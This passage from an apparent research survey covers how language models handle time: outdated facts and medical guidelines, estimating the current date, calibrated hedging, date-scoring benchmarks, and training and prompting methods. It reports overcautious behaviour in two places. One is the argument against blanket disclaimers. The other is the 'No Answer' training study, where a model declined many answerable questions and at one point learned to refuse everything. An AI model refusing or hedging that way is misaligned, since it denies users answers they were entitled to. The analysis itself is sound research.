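As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 questions concern facts that have changed, and the probe catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the rest. This would mean an AUROC of about 0.88 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The system would run 260 searches instead of 1,000, 80 for changed facts and 180 unnecessarily, and would miss 20 outdated answers. A fair test would compare this with a much simpler rule, such as searching whenever a question asks who holds a position. Using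 the probe also requires access to the model's activations.

### Outdated medical knowledge

Medical advice changes less cleanly than the name of an office-holder, which changes on a known day. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive guidelines from the same organisations and turned 721 differences between them into multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

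GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B chose the current one 55 per cent of the time and the outdated one 25 per cent. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which is consistent with older answers accumulating there over time. Models may also do well on guidelines published just after their cutoff because the trials behind a guideline are usually published first.

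When Guan and colleagues asked the same questions about the year of the earlier guideline, accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 per cent of its previous level. They see this as a possible sign that models forget older medical knowledge. But a model that remembered both versions would still get every one of these questions wrong if it always chose the newest recommendation. This would be the reverse of stale recall, since the model would be applying current advice to an earlier year.

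In another test, researchers asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time for only 3.6 per cent of the guidelines. For 78 per cent, its answers fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, and often switched back and forth between neighbouring years. The scoring may be strict, since a few stray answers among the 54 for each guideline could put that guideline in this group. Even so, a model that agrees with a treatment for 2015, rejects it for 2016 and accepts it again for 2017 has no usable record of when the advice changed.

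Search tools helped GPT-5, but not consistently. With one set of tools, its accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.3 per cent on current guidelines and from 37.7 to 51.9 per cent on earlier ones. With another, it fell to 76.6 per cent on current guidelines and rose to 43.6 per cent on earlier ones. In one failed case, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, and the researchers think conflicts among these documents led the model to the wrong answer.

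## What would a calibrated answer about time look like, and how can it be tested?

GPT-5 could not settle every question by searching, and many models have no search tool or only one old article as evidence. A model can still give probabilities that fit its evidence and word its answer to match those probabilities.

A full answer about the present date, or about when a text was written, gives a probability for each possible date. A model can shorten this to a best guess and a range. If the model is calibrated, about 80 per cent of its 80 per cent ranges contain the true date. The answer for a claim is the probability that it still holds. Bayes' rule already gives the distribution for a text's date, but judging the present date and whether a claim still holds each need their own formula.

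### A distribution for the present date

Without a date in its prompt, a model can build an estimate from three quantities:

present date = training cutoff + delay before release + time since release

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example because its whole history is known. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, its training data ran to July 2025. The date in the model's full name, 29 September 2025, puts its release about two months later. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026, after 14 months of service. If people used it equally throughout, a given conversation was equally likely to take place on any day in those 14 months.

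The middle of that period is 30 April 2026, nine months after the training data ended. An 80 per cent range runs from mid-November 2025 to mid-October 2026. There was a 22 per cent chance that the year was 2025 and a 78 per cent chance that it was 2026, so the model's best answer was 2026, even though it had no training data from that year. July 2025 was not a possible answer, because Anthropic hadn't released the model yet.

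A model can't learn its own release and retirement dates in training because both come later. It can use the history of earlier models instead. The table combines those models' retirement dates with cutoffs from an older version of Anthropic's *Models overview*.

| Model | Training data up to | Date in full name | Retired | Middle of service, months after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 19 |
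| Claude Haiku 3.5 | July 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | November 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | March 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 9 |

Adding nine or ten months to the cutoff would have worked well for all of these models except Haiku 3. A model that anyone can download needs a larger addition and a much wider range, because people may run it for years.

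Equal use throughout is a crude assumption, since many customers switch when a newer model comes out. If use of Sonnet 4.5 instead fell in a straight line from its release to zero at its retirement, the median date would move back to 1 February 2026 and the chance of 2025 would rise to 39 per cent, but 2026 would remain the best guess. For Claude Fable 5.1, which will stay available for at least a year from 1 September 2026, the choice of assumption changes the best guess. It is 2027, with a 67 per cent chance, if use is equal over that year, but 2026, with a 56 per cent chance, if use declines in a straight line.

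Most models place their own cutoff too early, which makes their estimate of the present date too early as well. Sonnet 4.5's knowledge was most reliable only up to January 2025. If the model had taken that month as its cutoff and added nine months, it would have guessed October 2025, half a year before the middle of its service.

A conversation can also narrow the range. If a user mentions something that happened on 1 March 2026, the model can rule out every earlier date and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For Sonnet 4.5, assuming equal use throughout its deployment, this moves the median date from 30 April to mid-July.

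"I cannot know" is a true answer from a model that has no date, but it doesn't help a user who needs at least a probable year, for example to work out how old a person born in 1990 is or whether a passport from 2016 is still valid. It also has a worse multi-option Brier score than the probabilities from the first calculation. If we treat it as equal chances for 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027, it scores 0.75, while the calculated 22 and 78 per cent have an expected score of 0.34. Stating 2025 with certainty, as a model would if it took its cutoff for the present, has an expected score of 1.56.

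A good short answer from Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been: "Probably 2026. I have no date in this conversation, but people usually use models like me for a year or more after their training data end."

### How long does a claim stay true?

The simplest model of change assumes that a claim has the same chance of becoming false in every month. If officials stay in a post for four years on average, about one in 48 leaves each month. The chance that someone survives 18 such months is (47/48)¹⁸, or about 0.68. With ever shorter steps, this becomes the survival formula:

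P(still true after *t* years) = exp(−*t* / mean duration)

For a text that is 1.5 years old, the formula gives exp(−1.5/4), or about 0.69. A model that reads this text and knows nothing else about the official should be about 69 per cent sure that the official is still in office.

Often the model doesn't know the text's age. Suppose the text is equally likely to be half a year old or three years old, perhaps because the page's date may have been refreshed. The formula gives 0.88 for the first age and 0.47 for the second, and the model has to average these probabilities to get 0.68. Averaging the ages first gives 1.75 years and a result of 0.65, which is slightly too low. The error is larger for facts that change quickly. With a mean duration of one year, the correct answer is 0.33, but averaging the ages first gives 0.17.

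The same method works when the present date is uncertain. Suppose Sonnet 4.5, with no date in its prompt, reads a text from 1 January 2025 about the same kind of post. The probability that the text's claim still holds, averaged over the model's 14 months of service, is 0.72. If the model assumes it is the end of July 2025, it gets 0.87 and will sound much too sure.

The formula needs a mean duration, which differs between kinds of fact. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces RecencyQA, a set of questions for this purpose. Most earlier benchmarks only separate current from outdated information, while RecencyQA covers how often an answer is likely to change and whether that rate depends on context. For example, a government's travel advice for a country might stand for years in peacetime but change weekly during a war.

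Choosing too broad a category gives poor results even if its average is right. Suppose half of the posts in a category change hands every year on average and half every seven years, so the overall mean is four years. After 1.5 years, the true share of people still in post is 52 per cent, well below the 69 per cent that the formula gives.

The assumption of a constant rate fails for offices with fixed terms. If a mayor has a four-year term and can't stand again, an article that names the mayor in the first spring of the term is almost certainly still correct 18 months later, while one from the final year is certainly out of date. For an article published at an unknown point in the term, the probability that the mayor is still in office 18 months later is 1 − 1.5/4, or 0.625. If mayors can stand again and half win a second term, it rises to 0.81. The assumption also fails for scheduled changes.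 A tax rate that parliament reviews every April can be relied on in February but may have changed by May, however long rates last on average.

Some statements indicate when they will stop being true. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on whether AI agents notice that their memories of a user are out of date, uses a language model to estimate the latest date on which a statement could still apply. The instructions are to calculate the exact day for a phrase such as "for 6 weeks", to use common sense for a temporary condition such as an urgent deadline, and to choose a date far in the future for a move to a new city. This works for the benchmark because its questions must be asked while the statement could still hold. A model answering a user should use probabilities for a move to a new city too, since people do move again.

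### Three ways to word the answer

Suppose it is December 2026 and a model finds an article that names Z as the chief executive of a company. The model correctly dates the article to June 2024. If chief executives stay four years on average, the chance that Z is still there is about 54 per cent. The model could state flatly that Z is the chief executive, give a general warning that its information may be out of date, or say that Z was the chief executive as of June 2024.

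| Answer | Accuracy | Honesty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive is Z." | Wrong almost half the time | Conveys a certainty that the evidence doesn't support | Good when right, but the reader can't tell when that is |
| "My information may be out of date, so please check an official source." | Never wrong | True, but hides what the model found | Low: the reader has no name to check |
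| "As of the article's 2024 text, Z was chief executive. That is over two years old, so there may be a successor by now." | Right even if Z has left | Matches the evidence | The reader has a name, a date and a reason to check |

The second sentence of the dated statement matters because, if Z had almost certainly left, "In 2024, Z was chief executive" alone would be true but still mislead someone who asked about the present.

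A dated statement can also be false because its date is wrong. If a model relies on the date on the reposted magazine article, it will write "As of June 2024, X was chief executive", which is false, and the precise date makes it more convincing. The model should instead use the date it has inferred for the text and state any doubt about it, as in "An article that appears to be from 2021 names X as chief executive."

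### How much should a model hedge?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and it counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if they are meant to placate people or avoid controversy.

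The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists outdated information as one source of uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does. The warning should be clearer when the doubt is greater or the consequences are more serious. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

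The two rules can lead to different answers. If a user asks out of idle curiosity who coaches a football club, knowing that the model has a 69 per cent chance of being right may not change what the user does. OpenAI's rule of thumb might then allow a plain answer. That answer would still fall short of Anthropic's rule, because it conveys more confidence than the model has.

OpenAI's ranking gives no numbers, but invented ones show how it could work. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If *p* is the chance of being right, the plain answer beats the hedged one when

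*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 0.88. The hedged answer beats silence when *p* is above about 0.38. For a post with a mean tenure of four years, the model should give a plain answer if its source is less than six months old, hedge up to about 3.8 years, and then give no answer. If a confident mistake costs 10 instead of 2, as it might for a drug dose, the threshold for a plain answer rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

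The ranking doesn't include statements tied to a date, which can be correct about 2021 without claiming anything about the present. Past 3.8 years, such a statement would usually serve the user better than no answer.

The best argument for frequent hedging is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to which facts have changed. If a model can't identify its stale claims, it can't limit its warnings to them. An unnecessary warning takes a few seconds to read, while a superseded drug recommendation could do serious harm.

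A warning on every answer doesn't help readers tell which claims are stale. Suppose one claim in ten is stale. If the model warns about every claim, a claim with a warning still has a one in ten chance of being stale. If it warns about 80 per cent of stale claims and 20 per cent of current ones, a warning raises the chance to 31 per cent, and its absence lowers the chance to 3 per cent. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT already has a general notice to check important facts, so a model that repeats it adds nothing. Football clubs change coaches more often than states change capitals, so a model can warn more readily about coaches, even without information on which ones have left.

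Askell and colleagues give another reason to avoid fixed warnings. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the user, would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Training a model to mention its cutoff in every reply could plausibly have the same effect.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the Spec's advice on uncertainty may have changed since the 2025 version.

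On the whole, the case against blanket disclaimers is stronger, because dropping them doesn't require giving fewer warnings where they matter. The Model Spec has an example of the difference. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the approved answer comes from a web search and begins "As of January 8, 2025". The rejected answer also cites its source, the 2022 census, but wrongly presents that old figure as what the population is "currently".

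### Scoring a distribution over dates

Testing these judgements requires a score for uncertain dates. Three common choices are the Brier score, the continuous ranked probability score, and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true date. They treat near misses differently, but lower is better for all three. In this example, a text is from 2021, and each model gives probabilities for whole years.

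| Answer | Brier score | Continuous ranked probability score | Logarithmic score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for 2021, 50% for 2024 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 100% for 2022 | 2 | 1 | Infinite |
| 100% for 2024 | 2 | 3 | Infinite |

The continuous ranked probability score is the most suitable for dates because it penalizes larger errors more, and being three years out usually does more harm than being one year out. The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat those two errors as equally bad. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to any model that assigns zero probability to the true date, so one such mistake in a thousand texts makes the average infinite.

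To measure calibration separately, testers can count how many of a model's 80 per cent ranges contain the true date. A model could pass this check with ranges that are far too wide for most texts and far too narrow for the rest, so testers also need the overall score.

OpenAI's guidance makes such measurements harder because its models should, by default, express doubt in phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked. Testers can ask for a percentage in a separate prompt, but then they also have to check that the ordinary answer conveys the same confidence. If a model gives a claim 55 per cent when asked but otherwise states it flatly, its percentages may be calibrated, but its ordinary answers mislead users about its confidence.

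### What current benchmarks measure

FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues developed, is one of the best-known tests of up-to-date knowledge. Its 600 human-written questions range from facts that never change to facts that change within a year, and some rest on a false premise. Most benchmarks about time are fixed snapshots. Piryani and colleagues name FreshQA as one of the exceptions because its developers update it periodically, which takes a lot of work.

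The updates are needed because an answer key goes out of date like any other document. If the key still names X, a model that correctly names X's successor is marked wrong. According to Sobhani and colleagues, research in 2026 showed that ageing benchmarks unfairly penalise up-to-date models in this way.

FreshQA measures whether a system gives the right answer on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from assuming the wrong year, misdating a page or misjudging how fast the fact changes. The score also gives no credit for a well-judged probability, so a model that is 55 per cent sure gets the same mark as one that is certain if both give the same answer.

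The form of the question matters too. *evolveQA* (2025) has 922 questions on changes in Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and in reports from the World Health Organization. Sobhani and colleagues report that models' accuracy was 6 to 31 per cent lower on evolving facts. When answering in their own words, models often gave the outdated answer even when they could pick the current one from a list. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate how well models give current answers in ordinary use.

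Several newer tests change one date while holding the others fixed, so researchers can identify what caused an error, but the tests' coverage has gaps.

| Test | Text's true date | Displayed date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, invented publication dates | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |
| Ouyang and colleagues, old and new Wikipedia versions | Varied | Always correct | Fixed |
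| Ahmed and colleagues, matched dates | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Oh and colleagues, capture dates | Fixed | Varied (capture date only) | Fixed |
| *ViAdminShift* | – | – | Varied |

*ViAdminShift* comes closest to testing both kinds of error. It asks about places that the reform left unchanged and places that it merged into others, so a model can't do well by assuming that everything has changed. It also compares the effects of putting the same date in the system prompt, the question, an earlier turn of the conversation and the output of a tool. But it tests what models remember, and has no documents with true and false dates. All of its changes come from a single reform, so a model that has learned about that reform may get hundreds of answers right at once. This makes the test effectively much smaller than its number of questions.

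### A test that varies all three dates

A fuller test could start with a few hundred claims about officials, prices, rules and places, each with an official record of when it was true. For each claim, the testers would find one archived text from each of 2022, 2024 and 2025 whose publication date they can confirm. They would show the model each text in four versions, with the correct date, a refreshed date, a date several years too early, or no date. The prompt would give the current date as January 2026 or December 2026, or leave it out. Three texts, four versions of each text and three prompts make 36 combinations for each claim.

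In every version, the model would give probability distributions for the present date and the text's date, along with the probability that the claim still holds. In a separate run, it would answer an ordinary user question.

Each change should have a predictable effect. Moving the present from January to December 2026 should lower the probability that someone still holds a post with a mean tenure of four years by about a fifth, but it should not change the probability that Alaska still has the same capital. Changing the displayed date should make little difference when the text contains firm clues to its age, though it may make some, because a date from a generally reliable site is evidence. The testers would need to tell the model how reliable each site's dates are, or show it enough pages to judge.

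A test of ordinary answers needs to penalize both presenting stale claims as current and casting doubt on claims that still hold. Suppose 70 of 100 claims still hold. A model that states all 100 without a caveat presents 30 stale claims as current. A model that adds a disclaimer to every claim avoids that error but casts doubt on 70 claims that are still true, and it would get a perfect score if the test counted only the first error. A model that warns about 24 of the stale claims and 14 of the current ones makes the first error 6 times and the second 14 times, and should score better than both.

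A model is right to hedge about a true claim if the evidence made it only 55 per cent likely. The testers could therefore count doubt as needless only when the evidence in the prompt made the claim at least, say, 95 per cent likely. The Brier score already penalises stated probabilities that are too high or too low.

The testers also have to choose the claims before looking up which ones changed. If they pick equal numbers of changed and unchanged claims, a calibrated model will seem to far overestimate how many still hold, because it will assign a probability of 69 per cent where only 50 per cent do. Even a random sample has to be large, because among 100 claims that a calibrated model rates at 70 per cent, chance alone will often produce anywhere from 61 to 79 true ones.

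Hidden clues can spoil such a test. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) requires the old and new versions of a fact to be identical except for the value that changed. In an earlier benchmark, the outdated versions carried a label, and removing it cut the comparison systems' accuracy by up to 14 points. However, once such clues are removed, a system can tell which version is newer only from the order in which it received them. That order would give the wrong answer for the reposted magazine article, so the fuller test should remove labels such as "outdated" but keep the natural clues in the text.

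A date can also enter the prompt without the testers' knowledge. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2026 finding that the standard prompt formats of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, and some companies that host models, insert the current date automatically. Changing only that date moved scores by up to 14 points on benchmarks unrelated to time. Testers therefore need to inspect the complete prompt, especially in versions meant to have no date. They should also include questions unrelated to time, to see how much of any score change comes from the altered prompt itself.

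Calibration about the present date is the hardest part to test. If testers ask a model for the date a thousand times on one afternoon, all thousand questions have the same right answer, and the model's range either contains it every time or misses it every time. To find out whether its 80 per cent range is calibrated, they would have to repeat the question for as long as the model is in use and give more weight to the months when more people used it.

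## Which training and prompting methods improve a model's handling of time?

Pre-training is the first chance to improve how a model handles time, because most documents reach the model without a reliable date. Dhingra and colleagues tried the simplest remedy in 2021 by writing the year in front of the text.

### Year prefixes in pre-training

Researchers further trained T5, an existing Google model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. The model had to fill in a missing name or date in each sentence, which began with a prefix such as "year: 2014". For comparison, they also trained one model on the same articles without prefixes, and nine models on a single year each.

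The models then completed sentences about facts that change, such as who leads a government or which team an athlete plays for. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
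| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

These gains are modest, especially since the model without prefixes apparently wasn't given the year during testing either, so it had to give the same answer for every year. For 2011, it named Theresa May as head of the British government, while the model with prefixes correctly named David Cameron. The smallest version of T5 gained nothing from the prefixes, and the largest gained about two points.

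No model foresaw a change that happened after 2018. The prefix helped with 2019 and 2020 only where the 2018 answer was still right.

Year prefixes also improved the model's calibration. As the researchers moved the prefix year from 2019 to 2029, the probability that the model with prefixes gave to the 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that hadn't. The model had therefore learned something about how long different facts last. In a separate test of 86 handwritten questions, it was less certain about the host city of a future basketball game than about the future location of Seattle's Space Needle. But for years after 2022, it became less certain even about the location of things that never move.

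Prefixes also reduced the training needed to update the model. When the researchers added articles from 2019, the model needed 10,000 further training steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it kept its knowledge of earlier years.

### What happens if the prefix is wrong?

The method depends on the prefix being true. Dhingra and colleagues took their dates from each article's web address or HTML, and publishers can get both wrong. Even a correct publication date is only a rough guide to the time a sentence is about. Just 2.1 per cent of the sentences in their collection mention the year the article appeared.

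*Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (Cao and Wang, 2022) showed that adding a date to the input can strongly affect what a model writes. They fine-tuned a model to summarise news articles that began with a line such as "Today is 18 January 2015." One article, from 9 February 2017, reported a quarterly loss at News Corp. Without the date, the model wrote that the loss covered the first three months of the year, which had not yet finished. With the date, it correctly wrote "the three months to December". When they changed the date to 9 March, the model again wrote that the loss covered the first three months of the year, which would still not have finished.

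Cao and Wang warn that inaccurate timestamps could make models produce false statements. They mention documents first published on paper and digitised later, but a refreshed web page creates the same risk. If the magazine article about X enters training with the prefix "year: 2024", the model learns that X was chief executive in 2024.

A few wrong date prefixes needn't ruin the method. Suppose that four in five pages with a 2024 prefix date from 2024 and name Y, while the rest are reposts from 2021 that name X. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will give Y 80 per cent and X 20 per cent. It has learned how reliable the prefixes are on average, but it still divides its probability between the two names, which the prefix was meant to prevent. If the reposts also contain clues to their age, such as "the merger two years ago", the model can learn to give X a higher probability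 when it sees them.

Developers could encourage a model to check a document's date prefix against its contents by deliberately misdating some training documents. The model would then predict the text better if it made that check. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in their fine-tuning examples, but this doesn't test the idea because they moved all the years by the same amount, which left no conflict for the model to notice.

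### Lessons from other labels

Research on other labels suggests how to add dates to training documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the website's name before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and uses plain documents for the rest, because models trained only with labels did worse when the labels were missing. Date prefixes would probably need a similar final stage, since few users begin a question with one.

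*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with each document's full web address did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. A full address can contain a date, as the CNN timeline's did, so this kind of training may already teach models a little about when pages appeared.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) also tests labels placed after the document, which the model has to predict. If the label were a date, this would train the model directly to date documents, and users wouldn't have to supply one. False dates would still train it to misdate documents, but developers could avoid this by using only dates they had confirmed from another source.

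### Models that have never seen later text

Some researchers need a model with no information from after a certain date, usually to test forecasts on past events. He, Lv and colleagues built a family of chat models for this purpose, each trained only on text from before its own cutoff (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025).

*DatedGPT* (2026) dates each page by when a crawler saved it rather than when it was published. This is a safer way to keep out later text, but old pages in the crawl can still give a model an effective cutoff well before its official one.

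Fine-tuning can give a model knowledge from after its cutoff, because the people or models writing the example responses have that knowledge. *DatedGPT* therefore builds its examples from documents that predate each cutoff. It uses Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, to pick suitable documents, so present-day judgement may still slightly influence the examples.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines several such models, each trained on a different two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the others. This reduced errors based on future knowledge by up to 15 per cent, but it also removes some recent knowledge. For a question dated November 2018, the system can't use the slice for 2017 and 2018, so its newest information is almost two years old.

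### Teaching a model to use its newest knowledge

An ordinary model has the opposite problem and often gives an old answer even though it has learned a newer one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this with fine-tuning. They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022.

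Researchers compared three methods for improving a model's handling of time, including a prompt and a form of fine-tuning. The prompt gave five example questions with answers from 2022 and ended with "as of year 2022, the answer is". The fine-tuning used 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and didn't mention a year. Because training a model on facts it has never learned can make it more likely to invent others, the researchers preferred questions that the model already answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts.

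The third remedy, adaptive fine-tuning, allowed for gaps in the model's knowledge. For each question, the researchers looked for the latest year for which the model could produce the answer. They then trained it to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year and that year's answer.

| Llama 2 70B | F1 against the 2022 answer | F1 against the best-matching answer from any year |
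|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The second column rose by more than half while the third barely moved. The model had hardly learned any new facts, but it chose recent facts more often. Two checks support this reading. The model improved no more on questions that resembled the training examples than on others, and fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't make it more up to date.

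The prompt did almost as well as fine-tuning on 2022 answers. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that it works when nobody states the year. But the fine-tuned model will still give 2022 answers in 2026, whereas a developer can change the year in a prompt at any time.

Adaptive fine-tuning scored slightly lower on 2022, but its answers are more honest because the reader learns how old the information is. The scores cover only the answer itself, so a model could state the wrong year without losing points. Even with the best method, the model's answers matched some year between 2000 and 2023 about twice as well as they matched 2022, possibly in part because training data contain so little about the last months before a cutoff. Llama 2 was easier to adjust to 2019 than to 2022.

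### Training a model to say that there is no answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer. GPT-4o was asked who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967, and was given an article that mentions no husband for those years. It named Pierre Fabre, whom she married in 1968. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reply "No Answer" in such cases.

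The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by a stronger OpenAI model, keeping only the examples that ended in the right answer (2,119 for the easier of two question sets and 1,045 for the harder one). They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated four responses to each question and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

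| Response | An answer exists | No answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | Up to 2, depending on how well it matches | 0 |
| "No Answer" | 0 | 1 |

Every response in the required format earned another 0.5. On the easier questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised by 20 per cent compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. On the harder set, it led the model to answer more of the questions it should have declined.

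The small model also gave the exact answer more often than GPT-4o, by 3.46 points on the easier questions and 5.80 on the harder ones. But GPT-4o had no special training for the task, and it beat the small model on the easier questions when it received only the sentences relevant to the date.

The gain came with mistaken refusals. In the easier test, the model declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions, but also 228 of the 2,544 that had an answer. Those 228 were only 9 per cent of the answerable questions, but they made up nearly two-thirds of all refusals.

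The reward helps to explain these results. Let *u* be the chance that no answer exists and *a* the chance that the model's answer is right if one does. Leaving out partial credit, refusing pays better when

*u* > 2*a*(1 − *u*)

If the model is 90 per cent sure of its answer, assuming the question has one, it should refuse only when *u* is above 64 per cent. A wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal both earn zero reward, so a model that knows an answer exists but can't find it loses nothing by guessing. To match OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, which places declining to answer above answering wrongly, the reward would need to penalise wrong answers.

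The mix of questions matters just as much. Only 12.4 per cent of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised this to 50 per cent, the model learned to refuse everything, including all 2,544 answerable test questions. They suggest that it took this shortcut because refusing is much easier to learn than finding answers. The average rewards are consistent with this explanation. When half of the questions are unanswerable, constant refusal earns 0.5 on average, and constant answering earns more only if the model gets over half of the answerable questions right. With the original mix, getting 8 per cent of them right would be enough.

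The skill didn't carry over to other subjects either. In a set of 3,000 general reading questions, 1,531 had no answer. The untrained model recognised 1,266 of these, though it also refused to answer most of the questions that did have answers. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it recognised 11. All of these tests measure whether a model can tell if a supplied text contains an answer, so they don't show whether it can learn to decline when its own knowledge may be out of date.

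### What developers tell their models about the date

Prompting is the cheapest way to improve a model's handling of time, and the only one available to most people who build on a commercial model. Anthropic gives the models in its own apps the current date and their training cutoff, along with advice on answering questions about things that may have changed. Developers who use the API have to write their own instructions.

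A guide on the website Tabbit presents two prompt lines as official advice for Google's Gemini 3 models. One tells the model to follow the provided date when it writes search queries, and ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year." The other gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

Anthropic's instructions affect how a model words its answer, while the Gemini reminder affects what it searches for. A model that treats 2024 as the current year may search for "best phones 2024" and find several old pages that agree with one another. If the year in the reminder is typed by hand, it becomes wrong every January. An earlier version gave the year as 2025. Using software to insert the date avoids this problem.

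Telling a model its training cutoff is useful because models tend to place it too early. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed its own cutoff 19 months too early. A Gemini model given both its January 2025 cutoff and the current date, December 2026, can work out that 23 months have passed since its cutoff.

It is less clear whether a reminder helps a model that rejects the date, since Gemini rejected the correct date in its prompt in Kaufman's example. According to a Google Cloud guide, Gemini 3 may similarly fall back on its training when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by saying that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth and anything missing from it as untrue.

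Instructing a model to follow the supplied text might make it accept the date, but Ahmed and colleagues found that this instruction also makes outdated documents more harmful. A developer would do better to limit the instruction to the date.

### Side effects of a date in the prompt

A date can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six downloadable models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They varied only the date in the system prompt, between 2024 and 2026. In a typical test, 6.6 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

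Some answers switched from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so overall accuracy usually changed by only about two points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent of the answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the switching is therefore noise, and none of the accuracy losses from dates in that period was statistically significant. Setting the clock incorrectly to 1970 or 2000 had effects of a similar size.

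This makes small tests of date instructions unreliable, though it is no reason to leave the date out. In a test of 96 questions, about six answers could change just because the date is different. Developers who want to know whether a new instruction helps should try it with several dates. They also need to record the dates they used. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used testing programs, and none of them fixes the date by default.

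### Telling a model to assume an earlier date

If a model can use the date in its prompt, researchers could run a backtest by telling it that today is a past date. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models then ignore what they know about later events. In separate tasks, they asked models for a company's share price a year after the pretend date, the exact day of an unpredictable event, and notable research papers published before the pretend date.

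In the first two tasks, the researchers counted only cases where the model could recall the later fact when asked directly. The table shows how often later knowledge appeared in the answers. For the second task, the pretend date was one week before the event.

| Task and model | Date only | Plus an instruction not to use later information | Date only, then the model checks its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
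| Share prices, GPT-4o | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| Share prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 44% | 26% |
| Share prices, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 6% | 7% |
| Days of events, GPT-4o | 67% | 38% | 34% |
| Days of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Days of events, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 20% |
| Research papers, GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 81% |
| Research papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 81% | 40% |
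| Research papers, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 77% | 39% |

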